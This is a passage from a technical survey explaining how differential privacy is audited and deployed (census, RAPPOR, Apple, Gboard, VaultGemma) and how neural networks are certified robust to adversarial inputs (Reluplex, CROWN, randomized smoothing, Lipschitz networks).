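| VaultGemma-1B, AG | 90.7% | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| VaultGemma-1B, MNLI | 59.9% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

Raising epsilon from 3 to 8 greatly weakens the privacy guarantee but recovers only one or two percentage points. Larger models or more data might improve the results.

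Private training tends to lose more accuracy on unusual cases. A model can't learn much about a condition that only a few patients have, because the method hides whatever only a few examples show. But a private model with good training accuracy is guaranteed to have good test accuracy, since it can't memorise individual examples. This is the kind of risk bound that PAC-Bayes researchers look for, though it requires i.i.d. data.

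DP-SGD also needs more computation. Ordinary training computes one average gradient for a whole batch, which graphics processors do efficiently, whereas DP-SGD needs a gradient for each example. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* says that recent software has removed most of this overhead. But private training works best with very large batches, which also take a lot of computation.

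### Auditing: attacks as a test of the proof

If a bug makes the noise too small, the model becomes more accurate, so ordinary testing makes the faulty program look better than a correct one. Researchers look for such bugs by attacking the program. In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a particular example was in the training data. The definition implies that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

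for every such attack. An attack that does better than a claimed epsilon allows therefore disproves the claim, and its success rate gives a lower bound on the real epsilon.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the published code for backpropagation clipping. The method's developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with an epsilon of 0.21, about 30 times lower than the state of the art. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard data and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. The guess was correct for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. With 174 false positives, an epsilon of 0.21 would allow only about 216 true positives. After allowing for chance, Tramèr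 and colleagues concluded that epsilon was above 2.79.

The noise was 4,096 times too small because the code clipped gradients that it had already divided by the batch size, then divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the code. Two of them, Joseph Near and David Darais, later co-wrote the US standards agency's advice on judging privacy claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025).

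Refuting the claim with 99% confidence would have taken only 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor. Training 1,000 large language models is impractical, but *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes a method that found a similar clipping error from a single training run. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) audited a program that clipped gradients after averaging them, and showed that its true epsilon was above 35, not the claimed 1.27. The paper warns that its audit would probably miss a bias in how a program picks its batches. An audit can refute a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because a better attack might still succeed.

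Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, instead ran each program on two neighbouring data sets with identical random numbers and compared the intermediate results. If a value that should not depend on private data differs between the runs, the program leaks private information. If the input to a noise step changes by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation.

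Most of the bugs were in the code around the noise mechanisms. Diffprivlib's linear regression calculated a sensitivity from a feature's lower limit and ignored the upper one. MOSTLY AI's software ran two private steps on the same column but counted only one against the privacy budget. Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the data set, which is secret under its own definition of privacy. That leak matters mainly for small data sets. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

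Cebere and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which restrict programmers to combining vetted operations and track sensitivity automatically. Adopting one often means rewriting much of an existing system. Some specialised programming languages prove that a whole program is differentially private, but few practitioners use them because they are hard to learn and to connect to existing software.

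## Differential privacy in use: deployments, settings and disputes

An organisation can satisfy the definition of differential privacy with any epsilon, but a value of 0.1 gives a strong guarantee and a value of 20 a very weak one. To judge a deployment, we therefore need to know what it protected, how large its epsilon was and who insisted on it.

### Commuters, browsers and phones

The US Census Bureau launched the first large deployment of differential privacy in 2008, in OnTheMap, a web tool that shows where the people who work in an area live. Often only one person commutes between two city blocks, so an exact map would reveal that worker's home. Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify anyone. Ashwin Machanavajjhala, Daniel Kifer and colleagues fitted a noisy model to the real commuting data and generated artificial commuters from it. Their method satisfied a slightly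 weaker variant of differential privacy, with epsilon a little under 9. Twelve of the states that supply the employment records have data agreements that require noise, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026).

Google's RAPPOR followed in 2014, in the Chrome browser. Malware often changes a browser's home page, so Google wanted to know which home pages were common without learning any one user's setting. No regulator had asked for this protection. RAPPOR builds on the old survey technique of randomised answers. In the simplest version, the browser tosses a coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and reports "yes" or "no" at random. A true yes produces a "yes" three times as often as a true no does, so epsilon is ln 3, or about 1.1. The real system turns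 text into a string of bits and randomises each one. It also stores its first randomised version and reuses it, because averaging many reports with fresh noise would reveal the true answer. *Wired* reported in 2017 that Google put epsilon at 2 for one piece of data and at 8 or 9 over a user's lifetime.

Apple began collecting data such as emoji use and newly typed words in 2016, also with noise added on the device. It advertised differential privacy but did not at first publish its epsilon. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked it out by reverse-engineering macOS code. Each report had an epsilon of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total epsilon of 16 across four uses and renewed that budget every day. By composition, the total could reach 480 after 30 days. Apple objected that this sum assumes someone can link all of a user's reports, and said that it removes identifiers.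 It later published epsilons of 2 to 8 for each kind of data, with a cap on daily reports.

### Reconstructing the 2010 census

From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected the decennial census mainly by swapping, which exchanges some households' details with those of similar households elsewhere. It then attacked its own 2010 tables, treating each published statistic as an equation about unknown residents. Suppose two women and a man live on a block, and the tables give a mean age of 40 and a median of 36 for all three, and a mean of 33 for the women. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 66, so the man is 54. The median must be the older woman's age, so she is 36 and the other woman is 30.

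The Bureau used billions of published statistics to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for every resident. In its first results, 46% of the records matched a real person exactly, and 71% matched when age was allowed to be off by a year. After linking the records to commercial databases, the Bureau confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper replied that the experiment had no control group. On a populous block, a random guess at age and sex will often match someone who lives there. They simulated such guesses and concluded that chance would produce most of the Bureau's matches.

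In 2023 John Abowd, formerly the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues published a fuller study that addressed this objection. Using age bands instead of exact ages, they showed that an attacker could verify from published data alone that every record was right on 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. On those blocks, 3.4 million people differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer is always wrong for these people, but the attack was right 95% of the time. The study largely answers the objection about chance, but it doesn't show whether anyone would attempt such an attack.

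In a 2024 talk, *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, Damien Desfontaines gives reasons to think some people would. He quotes a state demographer who said it had been possible to build individual records from past census tables, though "a pain in the neck". He also describes a test that two researchers ran on simulated data with the 2010 protections. They compared two releases, looked for people whose recorded sex had changed, and identified 605 transgender children.

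### The 2020 census and its critics

For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a differentially private system, which works roughly as follows:

1. Count people by characteristics such as race and age group in the nation and in every state, county, tract and block.
2. Add random noise to these counts, but leave each state's total population exact.
3. Working down from the nation to the blocks, adjust the noisy counts until they are whole numbers, none is negative and the parts add up to the totals.

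The third step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing, but it introduces bias. If a block has no members of some group, its published count for that group can be too high but never too low. Since the totals must add up, the extra people are subtracted from the counts for places where the group is larger.

Demographers who tested early versions of the Census Bureau's differentially private data found errors that mattered for small places. In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard reported that trial files undercounted racially mixed areas and made it hard to draw voting districts of equal population. Alabama sued that March to stop the Bureau from using the method. A three-judge court declined to block it in June. The state later dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country drew districts from the noisy data.

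The Bureau responded to the complaints by weakening the privacy guarantee. It raised epsilon from 12.2 in the April 2021 trial files to 19.61 in the final redistricting data. Of that final total, 17.14 was for tables about people and the rest was for housing. The increase made the maximum permitted change in an observer's odds about 1,650 times larger.

Kenny and colleagues revisited the question in 2024 and found the new system about as accurate as swapping. Both methods usually caused errors no greater than the census's other errors, such as missed households, but the errors could be substantial in places with few people. These findings support both the Bureau's defence that the old tables also contained noise, which users couldn't see, and the demographers' complaint about small areas.

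In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, not because its mathematics was elegant. On this account, the Bureau set epsilon to get as much accuracy as it could at an acceptable risk, and the strength of the formal guarantee was secondary.

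### The 2026 ban on noise

The system may not be used again. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The order makes "coarsening", such as rounding or wider age bands, the preferred method and allows agencies to withhold figures only as a last resort. According to Jarosz and colleagues, Census leaders told a statistics conference in August that the ban covers differential privacy, swapping and most artificial data. The ban does not affect the published 2020 results.

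A Commerce spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but gave no examples when a reporter asked. Five professional bodies, in the PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), replied that the public will get less privacy, less usable data or both. Exact statistics make the equations in a reconstruction attack easier to solve, so an agency that stops adding noise has to publish fewer statistics to protect privacy.

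Abowd expects most mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). He led the adoption of the 2020 system, so he is not neutral, but the last redistricting file without noise partly supports his view. That file, from 1980, had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and block-level figures for only some areas. The 2023 reconstruction study also found that withholding enough data to give even partial protection would make the figures unusable for redistricting.

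The Bureau still interprets the confidentiality law as forbidding tables from which someone could reconstruct identifiable records. It has not shown how it will comply without noise. It promises trial data for 2030 in mid-2027 (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). OnTheMap's parent programme can keep using noise where state agreements require it, until the Bureau renegotiates those agreements. The order has already disrupted the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey. In August the Census Bureau (2026) could not give a release date for the 2025 results, which it later scheduled for 29 October.

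A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count, but Congress or the courts could make a ban harder to reverse. In September 2025, Representative August Pfluger introduced a bill with a section headed "Termination of differential privacy access". The bill would take effect six months after enactment, but three months after its introduction, congress.wiki (2025) showed no progress beyond committee referral.

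Republican groups in Florida have also sued over the 2020 census methods, which they say cost the state two seats in Congress, as Newsday (2026) reported. Differential privacy can't have cost Florida those seats, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine them. The suit also challenged how the Bureau filled in missing data for places such as student halls. Loyola Law School's case page, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, lists two dismissals in 2026. The court dismissed the first complaint because it was filed too late and the second because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court.

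### Keyboards and language models

Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word to type. Phones compute changes to a shared model from what their owners have typed and send those changes to a server, which combines them and adds noise. The privacy proof for ordinary private gradient descent requires random batches, but a phone takes part only when it is idle and charging. Google therefore used a variant, DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across steps so that the proof works without them.

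In 2023 Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and that Google would require them for future launches. More than twenty models were in use, and two of them also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic way to hide each phone's contribution from the server. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes. The team stated it as a number ρ, a measure of privacy loss suited to bell-curve noise, which converts to

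ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Their values of ρ lay between 0.2 and 2. With δ at one in ten billion, these values give an epsilon between about 4.5 and 15.6.

VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is a more ambitious test because it was trained entirely with differential privacy, at an epsilon of 2. Each training step used about 518,000 text sequences, since larger batches reduce the effect of the noise. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy.

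| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39% | 62% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 52% | 73% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68% | 74% | 50% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11% | 40% | near 0% |

The two models also differ in other ways, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Google said that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The steep fall on TriviaQA fits the theory, which predicts that private training will make it harder to learn facts that appear in only a few documents. In return, Google's researchers detected no memorization when they gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50.

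No developer of a leading general-purpose language model in 2026 has announced training it with differential privacy. Any developer that had done so would have good reason to advertise it, so probably none has. Customers expect these models to know obscure facts, and few would accept a drop in performance like VaultGemma's. Private training also requires more computing power, and for text it is often unclear whose privacy to protect. No major customer or regulator insists on differential privacy either. Developers can reduce memorisation more cheaply by removing duplicate passages from the training text, although this gives no provable privacy guarantee.

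### Is a large epsilon worth anything?

Taken literally, the census guarantee is very weak. With an epsilon of 17.14 and ignoring δ, an observer who thought some fact about a person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 97% sure of it. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told *Wired* in 2017 that an epsilon much above one was not very reassuring. *How to DP-fy ML* calls values up to 10 reasonable but classes anything higher as weak or no formal protection. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* notes that useful models often need a privacy budget so large that it gives little theoretical guarantee.

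Defenders of large epsilons cite experiments in which attacks on such models fail. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted a random number in the training text of a small language model. They could recover it after ordinary training, but not after training with clipping and noise, even with so little noise that epsilon was a billion. An epsilon of a billion guarantees nothing, so the theorem cannot explain the result. Clipping alone limits how much a single example can influence the model, and even slight noise interferes with exact memorisation.

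*Adversary Instantiation* helps explain the gap between proof and experiment. Its strongest attacker, who can tamper with training, extracted almost as much as the theorem allows, while attackers with more realistic powers extracted far less. The theoretical limit is therefore accurate for the attacker it assumes, who is much stronger than most real ones. The census figure is also a total over a great many tables, each of which used only a small part of it.

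Both sides are partly right. The experiments are good evidence about today's attacks, but not about future ones. An organisation that sets epsilon at 17 and points to failed attacks is relying mainly on tests, as AdaBoost's users rely on held-out data. Differential privacy still lets it add up privacy losses across releases and publish its method in full without weakening the protection, whereas a swapping system has to keep some of its settings secret.

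### How to evaluate a claim

The US standards agency, NIST, addressed these problems in its 2025 guidelines, SP 800-226. A 2023 executive order on AI had told it to help federal agencies evaluate claims of differential privacy. In the guidelines, Near and colleagues arrange the relevant questions in a pyramid. Epsilon and the unit of privacy (whose data, and how much of them, the guarantee covers) are at the top. The choice of algorithm and the correctness of the code are in the middle, and the security of the raw data and the way the organisation collected them are at the base. Each level depends on those beneath it, so a small epsilon is no help if a thief can copy the original records.

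The guidelines don't set a maximum epsilon. They do warn against comparing epsilons that have different units, and the major deployments show why.

| Deployment | Unit of privacy | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap | One worker's record | Just under 9 |
| RAPPOR | One user's setting | 2 per item, 8 or 9 over a lifetime |
| Apple | One day of a user's reports | Up to 16, according to Tang and colleagues |
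| 2020 census, redistricting data | One person or housing unit | 19.61 in total |
| Gboard | Everything from one device | About 4.5 to 15.6 |
| VaultGemma | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | 2 |

VaultGemma has the smallest total epsilon, but its guarantee is not clearly the strongest, because it covers single training sequences rather than people. If a person's address appears in ten sequences, the group rule raises the limit for all ten together to an epsilon of 20. Gboard's figure already covers everything a person has typed on the device. Apple's figure seems moderate, but it is a daily limit, so the total grows with each day of use.

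### Why the users are so large

In his thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines observes that the well-known uses of differential privacy almost always come from very large organisations, such as Google, Apple, Microsoft, Uber and the Census Bureau. He grants that selection bias may play a part, since researchers like to cite famous names and small organisations may not publish what they do. But he doubts that it explains everything, because good privacy is good publicity and a blog post takes little effort. In his 2024 talk he said that adoption was still much slower than he had expected.

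Desfontaines mostly blames a shortage of expertise. He says the software is hard to use, offers little help with choosing epsilon and often needs a specialist to meet an unusual requirement. At the time he worked for a company that sold such software, but the bugs that Cebere and colleagues found in 12 open-source libraries suggest he is right about the difficulty.

Differential privacy also works better for organisations with data on more people. With an epsilon of 1, the typical error in a count based on randomised answers is about 1% of a group of 10,000. The error grows only with the square root of the number of people, so for 100 million users it is about 0.01%. Google and Apple could collect useful statistics from very noisy reports, while a local clinic using the same method would learn little. Better software won't remove this disadvantage. The census's critics worried most about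 small places for the same reason.

Smaller organisations have used differential privacy with outside help. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, worked with Desfontaines's company to publish page views by country. In 2024 Israel's health ministry, working with academic specialists, released artificial records based on a year of births, with an epsilon of 9.98.

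## Robustness certification: proofs that small input changes cannot alter an answer

A robustness certificate is a proof that no sufficiently small edit to an input, such as a photograph, can change a trained model's answer. Researchers turned to such proofs because classifiers are easy to fool and defences without proofs kept failing. The proofs have remained valid as attacks have improved, but few products use them.

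### Adversarial examples and the defences that failed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Papers by Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2013 and 2014. A person may see no difference between a photograph of a dog and its altered copy, but the network labels the copy a horse. Attackers find the alteration with much the same calculation that trains the network, except that they change the pixels to increase the loss instead of changing the weights to reduce it.

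*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the years that followed as a game of cat and mouse. Researchers trained networks on examples from a one-step attack, and attackers responded by taking several smaller steps. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, seemed to work until Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it. In 2017 they also got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that many defences merely obscured the gradient that attackers follow, which stopped weak attacks but not better ones.

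Adversarial training has held up better than other defenses. It alters images during training to fool the network, then trains the network to label them correctly. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that testing such a network can only show that a particular attack failed.

### What a certificate covers

The certified radius of an input x is a distance r within which a model F provably gives the same answer. For every altered input x′,

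‖x′ − x‖ < r implies F(x′) = F(x)

Under this threat model, the attacker may know every weight and use any method, including ones nobody has invented yet, but must keep the change to the input smaller than r. The certificate doesn't cover other attacks, such as tampering with the training data or stealing the model.

The radius depends on how one measures distance. Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. One common measure is the largest change to any single value, so a radius of 8/255 covers changes of up to eight levels to every value at once. Another is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker limited to a Euclidean length of 1 could change one value by all 255 levels, or 100 values by about 25 levels each.

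Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds at a chosen radius. This is a lower limit on the model's test accuracy under any attack within that radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, which gives an upper limit.

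### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Some of the earliest proofs about a neural network of practical interest concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, which was inconveniently large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that fit in three megabytes. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer at an untested input.

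Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of these networks for whole regions of inputs. Each network has 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If someone fixed which ReLUs were positive, the network would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems, could check it quickly. But there are 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids trying most of them:

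1. Write the network as equations, and add the opposite of the desired property. For example, ask for an input with another aircraft directly ahead and the advice "clear of conflict".
2. Search for a solution with the simplex method, at first letting some ReLUs have impossible values, and repair these one at a time.
3. If a ReLU still needs repair after several attempts, split the problem into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is not.
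4. If some case has a solution, it is a counterexample. If no case has one, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues proved that, under the conditions they specified, the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had shown signs of this fault, and the designers planned to fix it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the designers judged the behaviour acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification (the formal statement of what the system should do).

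The proofs were slow. Proving one property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Pushing bounds through a network

Newer tools save time by working mostly with upper and lower limits on each neuron's value, which they calculate layer by layer for all inputs in the allowed region. If the winning label's score must stay above all the others given these limits, no permitted change can alter the answer.

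The simplest version, interval bound propagation, often gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose an attacker can set an input x anywhere from 0 to 1, and the network computes a "dog" score of ReLU(x + 2) and a "cat" score of ReLU(x + 1). The dog score lies between 2 and 3 and the cat score between 1 and 2. These ranges allow a tie at 2, so the proof fails, even though the dog score is always exactly 1 higher because both scores depend on the same x. CROWN, a method from 2018, proves this lead by expressing each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input.

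CROWN is less exact when a ReLU's input z can be either positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 3, CROWN bounds the ReLU with two straight lines, and the upper one is 3(z + 1)/4. At z = 0, this gives an upper limit of 0.75, although the true output is 0. Over many layers, such errors can make a proof fail even for a robust network. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slope of the lower line to tighten the bounds. Another, β-CROWN, splits the problem at z = 0, much as Reluplex does, and calculates bounds for each case on a graphics processor.

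*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines all these techniques. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Cases | Settled |
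|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGG-16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three tools settled every case within the limit of about two minutes per case, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since α,β-CROWN did better on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, than on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The benchmark cases are also not random samples. The transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method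 could verify, and some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only one pixel.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. NeuralSAT, one of the better tools, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT, which came tenth in the competition, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That may be a real advance, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also treat numbers as exact, although the computer that runs the network rounds them.

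### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it doesn't require analyzing the network's interior. The idea came from differential privacy, whose mathematics Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues applied to pixels instead of people's records in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Their certified radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with a direct one and proved the largest radius that the method allows.

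To classify an image, the smoothed model makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs an ordinary classifier on them all. Its answer is the label that wins the most votes. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p_A on a noisy copy and every other label has at most p_B. The certified radius, measured as Euclidean length, is then

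R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If all that is known about the other labels is that they share the remaining votes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5 and a 90% majority, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. This radius is derived from the worst classifier that could have produced the 90% vote, which divides the inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, 1.28 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image by one standard deviation, or 0.5, reduces that classifier's majority to 61%. Moving it by 0.64 reduces the majority to 50%, and beyond that the answer can change. The theorem holds for any classifier, just as the proof of private training holds for any data.

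A radius of 0.64 is small for a whole photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly can alter each value by only 0.42 of a level, while the noise in the smoothed copies has a standard deviation of about 128 levels. Changing every value by eight levels, which most people would hardly notice, is a change of length 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius. The certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in a few places, since it covers a change of up to 163 levels to any single value.

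Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a large network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each input. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. The sample size also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 with σ = 0.5, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

### The price in accuracy and computing

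The table compares accuracy on unaltered images with certified accuracy. For smoothing, both figures refer to the smoothed model.

| Data and method | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, bound propagation (2026) | 2 levels per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, bound propagation (2026) | 8 levels per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, bound propagation (2026) | 1 level per value | 41.9% | 28.4% |
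| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | Length 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | Length 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | Length 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certifiable models make more mistakes on unaltered images, and many of their correct answers still get no certificate.

Smoothing has improved considerably since 2019. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of a powerful existing classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet images against changes of length up to 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which uses the same setup, reports that the classifier is 88.6% accurate without smoothing. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a further significant gain from training the classifier to cope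 with the denoiser's errors.

Both methods need a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so certifying the standard set of 50,000 validation images would have taken about 64 days on one graphics processor. A prediction without a certificate needed 100 noisy copies of the image and took 0.15 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster, but it replaces the network with a local linear approximation, so its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

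Ladner and colleagues report running α,β-CROWN on 60,000 test cases for the three bound-propagation models in the table and three similar ones of different widths, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 cases, and these timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing. For one model, it left 14% of the images undecided, so that model's true robustness may be well above its certified accuracy. The images were tiny, at most 64 by 64 pixels. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes similar work on a cluster whose machines each had four H100 graphics processors and two terabytes of memory.

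Lipschitz networks avoid most of this computation. Their designers limit how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, which limits how fast the final scores can change. If the winning label leads by 0.9, and no change of length 1 can reduce a lead by more than 1.41, the certified radius is 0.9/1.41, or about 0.64. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a certificate takes only one pass through the network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls these networks the unquestioned state of the art on CIFAR-10 for changes of eight levels.

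*LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters and improves on earlier Lipschitz networks by nearly every measure. The exception is certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for input changes of length up to 108/255 (about 0.42). A 2022 design called AOL still has the highest score there, 49.0%, though its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%.

### Who uses certificates

Aviation is the most promising market. Regulators approve safety-critical equipment only with strong evidence that it works as intended, and in 2023 Europe's aviation safety agency and Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods to provide such evidence. Collins also supplied the competition's networks for estimating the remaining life of aircraft components. One requirement is that small errors in the sensor readings must not change the estimate much. Seven tools settled all 62 cases. But Ladner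 and colleagues describe the Collins networks as a realistic use case for future avionics, not as equipment in service, and the ACAS Xu networks were an early prototype.

Other small networks in the competition control simulated vehicles or predict flows in a power grid. MathWorks and Safe Intelligence, which offer verification software, helped pay for the event, so there is some commercial interest in checking networks before use. However, no major consumer product is known to rely on a certified radius. Cullen and colleagues, who work on certification themselves, say that research projects have stayed at low technology readiness levels.

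Attempts to certify language models are at an earlier stage. In the competition's chatbot benchmark, a language model turns each message into a list of numbers, which a tiny network then classifies. One version of this network detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers reworded each message in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting lists. The verifier had to show that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. It succeeded in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A successful proof doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

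Other researchers work on the language models themselves. *CertMoE* (2026) adapts smoothing to mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models, and *Lumos* (2025) aims to certify whole systems built around them. A useful radius is hard to define for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and an attacker can rewrite an entire prompt without changing its purpose. A certificate for a few changed words would cover only a small share of the prompts used to bypass a model's safeguards.

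### Why so few people use them

Certification has probably stayed uncommon more because it lowers accuracy than because it requires too much computation. Lipschitz networks certify an answer with almost no extra computation, and they have not become common either. Most buyers would notice if a classifier made several more mistakes in every hundred answers, but few would notice its certificate. Lower accuracy doesn't always prevent adoption, though. The Census Bureau accepted less accurate tables when it believed that the law required privacy protection.

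The threat model is a more basic problem. In the March 2026 talk *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, Szyller notes that the usual certificates don't cover rotations or colour shifts, and that certified radii are still tiny for complex tasks. Researchers can certify more natural changes, but small radii remain a problem. One benchmark in the 2026 competition covers slight movements of a robot's camera, as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is far less than most robots vibrate.

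A certificate doesn't show that an answer is correct. Cullen and colleagues point out that a classifier that always returns the same label would earn a certificate for every input. If an attacker has already altered an image, the model may certify the wrong answer. Benchmarks avoid this by counting only correct answers, but in deployment the correct answers aren't known. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certificates learn where not to look for adversarial examples. They fear that users will take the word "guarantee" literally and neglect other protections.

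A certificate for one photograph also does not apply to any other. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues combine smoothing with PAC-Bayes in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for adversarial risk in stochastic neural networks* to bound the error rate on unseen images under attack, but so far only for small data sets.

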